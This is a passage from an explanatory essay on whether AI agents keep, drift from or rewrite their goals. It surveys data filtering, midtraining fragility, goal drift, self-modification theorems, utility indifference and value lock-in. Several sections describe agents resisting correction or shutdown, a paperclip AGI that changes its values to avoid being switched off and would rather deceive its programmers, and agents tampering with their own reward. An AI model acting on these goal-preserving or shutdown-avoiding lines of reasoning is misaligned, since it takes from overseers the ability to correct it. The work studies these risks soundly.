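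The most durable results come from leaving material out of the pre-training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on hazardous biology from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering removed about 8% of the documents and did not noticeably affect the models' other abilities. Even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, the models still knew little about it. Training of the same length on unrelated encyclopedia text did not change their knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid safeguards that the team had added to other models after pre-training.

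This is probably because a short change can bring out knowledge a model already has, whereas someone has to supply knowledge it never had. The filtered models could still use the information when a prompt contained it, as expected, because the prompt supplied the missing bits.

Values are harder to leave out of training data, because a model has to learn what cruelty and greed are to understand people. Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from their training data, which lowered the rate of misaligned choices before post-training from 45% to 31%. This was a much smaller improvement than adding good examples had produced.

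### When 164 examples outweigh 190 million tokens

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) found that values learned before post-training can be very fragile. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and can either follow a charter of rules for sharing out the work fairly or always hire the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow the charter. They then trained it to follow instructions in general, and finally gave it 8,192 examples of the task.

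In one version, the crew the charter required was always the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive. When the team tested the model on cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. In another version, the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the right answer was the cheapest crew even though the charter required a different one. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. A model trained on documents about hiring the cheapest crew changed less. It chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the ambiguous examples, and 46% after the team changed 2% of them to favour the charter.

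The new evidence was stronger than the figure of 2% suggests. All 164 examples that could distinguish the motives favoured the cheapest crew. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well, so they provided almost no evidence about which to follow. If an agent that follows the charter would pick the wrong crew one time in ten, each of the 164 examples provides about 3.3 bits of evidence against that motive, and together they provide over 500. When the team also tried a mixture in which 10% of examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured the cheapest crew and the rest were ambiguous, both motives still became weaker.

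The change probably also took few bits to describe, since the model already knew both motives and only had to switch between them. After the switch, the model still remembered the charter and was more likely to follow it when doing so cost little extra. In ordinary conversation, it discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that had not switched, so asking it about its values would have missed the change.

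Later training can also weaken a motive without contradicting it. The team trained a smaller model on documents about the charter, then taught it the task through examples or reinforcement learning in which both motives always favored the same choice. After training on examples, the model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a comparison model that had never read about it. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still hired the cheapest crew.

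Most of these results come from a single run in an artificial setting, and AI companies may have better methods that they haven't published. Baines and colleagues report mixed evidence from the companies. Researchers at Anthropic found that training on documents about a model's constitution, a statement of the values it should have, improved its conduct, and that the improvements could last through reinforcement learning. Researchers at OpenAI found that the effects of similar training tended to disappear when they trained models to reason.

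### Drift without any training

An agent's goals can also seem to change during a long task, even though its weights stay the same. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of language-model agents, calls this goal drift and defines it as a tendency to move away from the instructed goal over time. The tests included tasks with competing goals and tasks where the agent first had to pursue one goal as a means to another. They covered contexts (all the text the model can read as it works) of more than 100,000 tokens. Every agent drifted more in long tasks that required it to adapt, and when something in the task pressured it to abandon its goal.

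Newer agents seem to be better at keeping to their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models traded stocks in a simulation with instructions to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund, and mostly kept to that goal even under pressure. But when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued in the same direction.

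One explanation is that an agent infers its goal from everything in its context. An instruction such as "maximise profits" is only a few tokens long, while the record of a long task may contain thousands of actions. If those actions served another goal, they are evidence that the agent is supposed to pursue that goal, and they may influence the model more than the instruction does. This could also explain why agents drift more in longer tasks, since the record keeps growing relative to the instruction.

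Goal drift of this kind changes how an agent carries out an instruction, but it may not affect the agent's trained values. If someone notices the drift, they can easily undo it by restarting the agent with only the original instruction, which removes the record that caused it. But agents that hand work to one another, or keep notes between tasks, can pass the drift on.

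## Whether an agent would edit its own values, and how it could protect them

An agent that can rewrite its own code could change its own values. The toy agent with 1,000 scored outcomes would need to write only 24 bits to reverse all its scores. Whether it would do so, or let somebody else do it, depends on how it judges the consequences.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent chooses actions by predicting their results and scoring them with its current utility function, and it would judge a rewrite of that function the same way. After the rewrite, the agent would act on the new function and usually achieve less of what the old one scored highly, so it will usually reject the change. It has the same reason to stop anyone else from making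 the change. In the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books, so that it works against its original goal.

This argument doesn't depend on the length of the rewrite. Suppose the toy agent can bring about any outcome, and that its favourite scores 255 and its least favourite 0. If it made the 24-bit reversal, its future self would bring about the outcome that now scores 0. If it installed a random table, which takes 8,024 bits, its future self would choose an outcome worth 127.5 on average by the present scores. The agent would therefore resist the reversal more strongly, even though it is the shorter change. An instruction to halve every score is about as short as the reversal, but the outcome its future self chose would be at most one point below its favourite by the present scores, because of rounding.

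Omohundro also predicts that an agent whose goals are implicit in its code will write them out explicitly, so that later versions can check their own changes against them. This would help the agent protect its goals, but it would also separate them from the rest of its code, so an editor who got past the protections could replace them with a short instruction.

The argument applies to whatever the utility function refers to, which may not be what the designers intended. If a chess robot's utility function is the number in a counter that records its wins, the robot can raise that number directly and stop playing chess without changing its utility function.

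Omohundro allows three exceptions, which all arise because an agent must store its utility function somewhere in the physical world. An agent might want the stored function to have a certain form. It might delete parts it never expects to use, if storing them takes a lot of resources. It might also add a desire for revenge and show this to its enemies, so that they believe its threats. He considers the first two unlikely in practice, though the case of the AGI that would leave the decoy W out of its successor resembles the first.

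### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into a set of theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At each step in their model, an agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. It can pick any function from a given set or keep the one it has.

Each step gives a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

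u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …,

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the utilities of successive steps. The discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much less the agent values utility that comes later. The total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

This leaves open which utility function the agent should use to score later steps, and which policy it should expect to choose its actions then. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent that differ on these points. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function and predicts the future as if its present policy will keep choosing its actions, no matter what it rewrites. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it expects the policy it will have after the rewrite to choose its actions.

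Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that playing well earns 0.6 per step and playing carelessly earns 0.1, and that γ is 0.9. If the agent plays one good move while it enters the command and then plays carelessly forever, the three kinds of agent give these values to its options:

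| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the rewrite because it can't score more than 10 by playing chess well. This is the best policy for any hedonistic agent that has the option (Theorem 14). In the worst case, the rewritten agent cares only about surviving to keep receiving its constant score, and may be hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off.

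The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself, so it may do so by accident. Theorem 15 proves that the agent expects the same value whichever rewrite it chooses. A Mars rover that drove into a rock and damaged its own computer would be making this mistake.

Theorem 16 shows that if the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will act just as well by the standard of its first utility function. To prove this one step at a time, suppose the agent is about to adopt a policy that would act worse after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, adopting this policy would lower its expected total utility, so an optimal agent would have chosen something else. The proof covers only situations the agent can reach, so a later policy may contain terrible instructions for situations that never arise.

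Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications. The ignorant agent also has such a policy, but no reason to prefer it over modifying itself. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, including those that choose at random between equally good options.

Description length does not appear in any of these theorems. The agent can install any function in the set in a single step, whether the function is ten bits long or ten billion. The chess agent's rewrite is short, but a hedonistic agent would value a very long program just as highly if it always returned 1. A realistic agent would reject the toy agent's 24-bit reversal but might accept a gigabyte of new code that made it a faster planner.

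The theorems also rest on strong assumptions. The agent has to know which of its actions will modify it and how. It has to be a perfect maximiser, and its rewrites can affect what it observes only by changing what it does next. The result doesn't cover a chess agent that leaves its utility function alone and tampers with the program that reports who won.

Even when the assumptions hold, the safe kind of agent is safe only with respect to its first utility function. If the designers made a mistake in that function, a realistic agent will resist correction. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned about people, the agent will want to stop learning.

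### Agents that are slightly careless

The assumption of perfect choice turns out to matter a great deal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose first choice may fall short of the best available by a small amount, ε. They show that by step t, the expected future utility that the agent has lost by modifying itself can be as large as

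min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

This happens because the agent's first version discounts later losses. It counts a loss of δ at step t as only γ^(t−1) × δ, and it may accept any loss below ε.

Suppose γ is 0.99, so the agent can expect at most 100, and ε is 0.01. The possible loss is 0.03 after 100 steps and 1.5 after 500. By step 918 the agent can lose everything. Making the agent ten times more careful delays this by only about 230 steps.

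The change responsible can be very short. An instruction such as "from step 918 onwards, do whatever scores lowest" needs 10 bits for the number, plus a few operations. The agent's first version loses less than 0.01 by adopting this instruction, so the agent could adopt it and still count as nearly perfect.

Other imperfections do not build up in this way. Tětek and colleagues also study perfect maximisers with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. Such an agent makes no change that it considers harmful, so it preserves its slightly wrong knowledge, and being able to rewrite itself does not make it do worse. The initial loss can still be large. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the utility function lowers the agent's utility by at most 2 out of 100, but the bound for 1% errors in its beliefs is 99.5, and the true worst case is at least half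 of that.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. From its own point of view, the agent never gives up more than ε. The losses matter to people who care about the distant future for its own sake and gave the agent a discount factor only to make planning manageable. The model also omits any way for people to correct the agent.

### When changing a goal pays

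Theorem 16 assumes that nobody reacts to the agent's utility function itself. If other agents can see what it wants, it may achieve more of its present goal by changing that goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions that would account for most such cases: the agent expects the change to leave it better off by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and they can at least partly observe its utility function.

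An agent can sometimes do better by its current utility function if it replaces that function, because the change itself brings the benefit. If only its behaviour mattered, the agent could behave as the new function requires and keep the old one. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain who will shoot you, and then destroy everything you value, unless you change what you want. Pretending to change would not work, because the villain has a brain scanner.

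Their main example is an AGI that wants only to make paperclips, and whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they will, and that otherwise it will make a million paperclips, so the expected number is 100,000. If it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, it might make only 500,000, but the chance of a shutdown might fall to 10%. The expected number would then be 450,000, so an agent that cares only about paperclips should make the change. It would rather deceive the programmers, but in the story it calculates that they would probably catch it.

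The change would probably take few bits to write, since the AGI already models its programmers. The AGI would then have a reason not to undo it, because the argument for goal preservation now applies to the new utility function. When the AGI in the story becomes powerful enough to ignore humanity, it no longer wants to. It searches its own code for any hidden mechanism its earlier self might have left to switch it back.

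How much an agent would change its values depends on its rivals. An agent far more powerful than any other has nothing to gain from impressing the others. Miller and colleagues expect an agent with a few powerful neighbours to make some changes, and one in ruthless competition with many equals to give up almost all of its original utility function. In that case each sacrifice gives an agent a slight advantage and those that refuse do not survive, so very different agents could end up with nearly the same goals.

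The examples depend on others being able to tell a real change of values from a fake one. An agent could help them by rewriting its utility function in a more readable form, as the AGI in the story does. But if reading another agent's code remains difficult, it may be easier for an agent to fake a change of values convincingly than to make one.

### When the old goal no longer makes sense

An agent that wants to keep its goal might still be unable to tell what the goal requires after its model of the world changes. Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its ontology, its model of what the world consists of. Suppose the agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects,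 so its utility function would refer to things missing from the model.

De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one. For each state s in the new model, a map φ assigns a probability to each state in the old model. The new utility of s is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. A second map translates from the old model to the new.

A program looks for the pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating the result back should introduce little error. The two models should also predict similar observations. The program measures the errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to record events with a code designed for the wrong probabilities.

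De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best pair of maps from ten runs matched the two ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one. The new second square matched the old second, the new fourth matched the old third, and the middle square was about half the old second and half the old third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

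The answer is less obvious if the agent's goal was the third square of the four. The same map gives the fourth square of the five a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. But someone might reasonably have meant "third from the left", which would be the middle square. The agent will walk to a different square under each reading, even though no bit of its stored utility function has changed.

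Choosing between two readings of one outcome takes 1 bit. If 1,000 outcomes each have two possible readings and no rule connects them, choosing a reading for every outcome takes 1,000 bits. The original utility function contains none of these bits, so trying to preserve its goals gives the agent little help, because it has no earlier judgment about these choices to protect.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states and is impractical to compute for large ones. A designer could avoid needing it by defining utility in terms of the agent's observations, which stay the same when its model changes. But the agent could then satisfy its utility function by tampering with what it observes.

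### Agents that do not resist correction

People who expect to make mistakes may want an agent that lets them change its values. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong uses a deliberately silly example to show why such an agent is hard to design. An agent assigns a 50% probability to the theory that only cakes have value and 50% to the theory that only deaths do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which theory is right.

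If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and expect a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will do whatever the answer favours. If it judges those actions by its present mixed values, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, for an average of 1, so it decides not to ask. It should have judged each action by the values it would have after hearing the answer, which gives an average of (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

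Even an agent that does this correctly may avoid asking if it can guess the answer. Suppose it knows the programmers will say "cake". Asking leads to one cake and a utility of 1, while not asking still gives 1.5. Armstrong would require an agent that can predict how its values will change to have already changed them. He admits it isn't clear how to build such an agent.

His alternative is the agent mentioned earlier, which is indifferent to a switch from utility function u to utility function v. It is indifferent because it receives a payment for the change. When the programmers send the signal to switch, its utility becomes

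v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch fails),

plus a constant from earlier changes, where E stands for the expected value. The signal passes through a random device that almost always lets it through, so that "the switch fails" is a real possibility, though a remote one.

Suppose the agent expects to achieve 80, as measured by u, if the switch fails, and 30, as measured by v, if it happens. After the switch it expects 30 − 30 + 80 = 80, the same as without the switch. If it arranged to receive a more easily satisfied function w, worth 90, it would still expect 90 − 90 + 80 = 80. It therefore has no reason to block the signal or to influence which new values it will receive.

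The agent still resists changes made any other way, because the compensation applies only to the official signal. The designers want this, but the indifference has drawbacks. Before the switch, the agent would destroy something worth 1,000 under v to gain 0.001 under u. It also has no reason to look after the equipment that delivers the signal, and might build other agents that lack it.

An agent of this kind could have values that take a billion bits to describe and still give them up in response to a one-bit signal. A realistic agent would resist that signal if it could, even if its values were very simple.

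### A hundred small steps

An agent that would refuse to make a large change to its values all at once might still make it in stages. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) tells a story in which Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would make him a murderer. But he accepts the same amount for a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1%, since he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity.

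Suppose each pill removes one point of Gandhi's reluctance, and each version of Gandhi is comfortable with losing up to 5 more points. The original Gandhi plans to take five pills and stop at 95%. But the Gandhi at 95% decides whether to take the sixth, and he is happy to go down to 90%. After 20 such decisions and 100 pills, he has no reluctance left. If each pill instead removes 1% of his remaining reluctance, he still has about 37% after 100 pills and needs 459 to get below 1%.

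The original Gandhi would be appalled by the result, and he could have predicted it. He mistakenly judges the first five pills as if he would stop there. What Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent would foresee the later decisions and judge them by its present values. It would refuse the first pill unless it could make sure that the series would end.

Alexander suggests that Gandhi could protect his values by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he ever takes a sixth pill. The boundary at 95% is arbitrary, but once he has committed to it, he would lose his possessions by crossing it. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a point that people settle on because it stands out. The 95% Gandhi would like to move the fence to 90%, so the arrangement has to be one he can't change.

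The number of steps has little effect on how long a description the whole change needs. If one pill takes b bits to describe, then "take this pill 100 times" takes about b + 7, since the number 100 can be written in 7 bits. An instruction that removes all his reluctance at once might be even shorter. The total change has large effects, but it needs little description because the steps all go in the same direction.

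Suppose instead that the toy agent repeatedly picks one of its 1,000 outcomes at random and gives it a random new score. Describing each step takes 18 bits, so the description of the total change at first grows by up to 18 bits a step. After about 450 steps, sending the whole new table is shorter, so the description stays below 8,024 bits however long the drift continues.

A rule that forbids long changes would not have protected Gandhi's values, since the change made by each pill has a short description, and so does the whole series. It would also do little about the random drift, which happens 18 bits at a time. A better rule limits how differently each proposed version would act from the original. To follow it, the agent needs an intact record of its original values and a reason to keep consulting that record after its values have begun to change. Outsiders who train an agent in small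 stages do not need any version's consent, so the agent can apply such a rule only to changes it controls.

### Three copies and a vote

Keeping an intact record is partly an engineering problem, and a majority vote between copies, as described earlier, is a standard solution. Suppose each copy of a value has a probability p of going wrong in a year, independently of the others. With three copies, the vote fails if at least two go wrong, which has a probability of

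3p²(1 − p) + p³,

or about 3p² when p is small. If p is one in 1,000, the vote fails three times in a million. If p is one in a million, it fails three times in a trillion.

Suppose each of the 1,000 scores in the toy agent's table has a probability p of one in 1,000 of going wrong each year. A single copy of the table then has a 63% chance of at least one error in a year. Keeping three copies and taking a majority vote on each score cuts that chance to 0.3%. With five copies, the vote on a score fails only if at least three copies of that score are wrong, so the error rate per score falls to about 10p³, or one in 100 million.

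This protection depends on regular repairs. If the agent corrects any outvoted copy every year, the chance of losing a given score over 500 years is about 0.15%. If it makes no repairs, each copy has a 39% chance of being wrong by then, and the vote fails 34% of the time. Once each copy is more likely to be wrong than right, voting is less reliable than using a single copy.

Keeping three copies of the agent's values and repairing them regularly cuts the chance of an accidental change from about one in 1,000 (10 bits of improbability) to about three in a million (18 bits), but it barely lengthens a deliberate edit.

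The calculation fails if one cause can affect every copy. Suppose there is a one-in-100,000 chance each year that a faulty software update corrupts all three. The overall failure rate is then about 13 in a million, and independent errors contribute only 3 of those. Adding more copies cannot bring the overall rate below 10 in a million. Storing the copies on different hardware, with software written by different teams, would help more.

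A deliberate editor can leave the copies alone and change the voting rule. Changing it to "take the majority, then subtract it from 255" reverses the agent's values even if every copy is intact and the votes are counted correctly. The agent could require a secret 256-bit key before accepting any change, but an editor who can reach the code that checks the key can delete the check in a few operations. Such protection lengthens the shortest edit only if the editor cannot reach some part of it.

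### How long goals could last

If an agent can store its goals reliably and wants to keep them, they might last for a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Such an institution would need the backing of most of the world's economic and military power when it began, and enough strength to defend itself afterwards.

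The storage part of the argument is hard to fault. Suppose the values take a billion bits to record, each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and the institution repairs errors annually. With nine independent copies, a bit would be lost only if five copies failed in the same place in the same year. Over a trillion years, the chance of permanently losing even one bit is about one in 8 million.

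A perfect record can still be open to different readings, as de Blanc's corridor shows. Human institutions often keep a founding text for centuries while its meaning shifts. Finnveden and colleagues answer that digital institutions could preserve whole minds as well as texts. In a dispute about what the founders wanted, the institution could restart an exact copy of a mind that held the original values and ask it.

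This would probably work for many disputes, but it is weakest when the world has changed the most. To judge a question about new physics or new kinds of minds, the restarted copy would first have to learn about them, and what it learned might change its values or make its old concepts useless. The institution could keep these changes from accumulating by deleting the copy afterwards and starting a new one. But two copies that learned the same facts in a different order might disagree, and the institution could not tell from the record which was right.

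Some researchers expect capable minds to be less stable than this. They argue that a mind that keeps making discoveries will eventually revise even the parts its designers considered fundamental, so a goal survives only if something in the mind actively maintains it. If so, an agent with a fixed value table and a fixed planner is a poor guide to how advanced agents behave. The argument is informal, and it is compatible with lock-in if preserving the goal is one of the things the mind works hardest at. It also suggests that protecting the file that stores an agent's values is easier than ensuring that the agent keeps maintaining its goal.

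Over such periods, events that corrupt every copy at once or disable the institution are also a greater threat. Even if the chance of such an event is only one in a trillion each year, there is a 63% chance that it will happen within a trillion years. If the institution has rivals, the pressures that Miller and colleagues describe could lead it to trade away its values deliberately. The case that its values could last for trillions of years therefore depends on it having no serious competitors, including any it might meet far from Earth.
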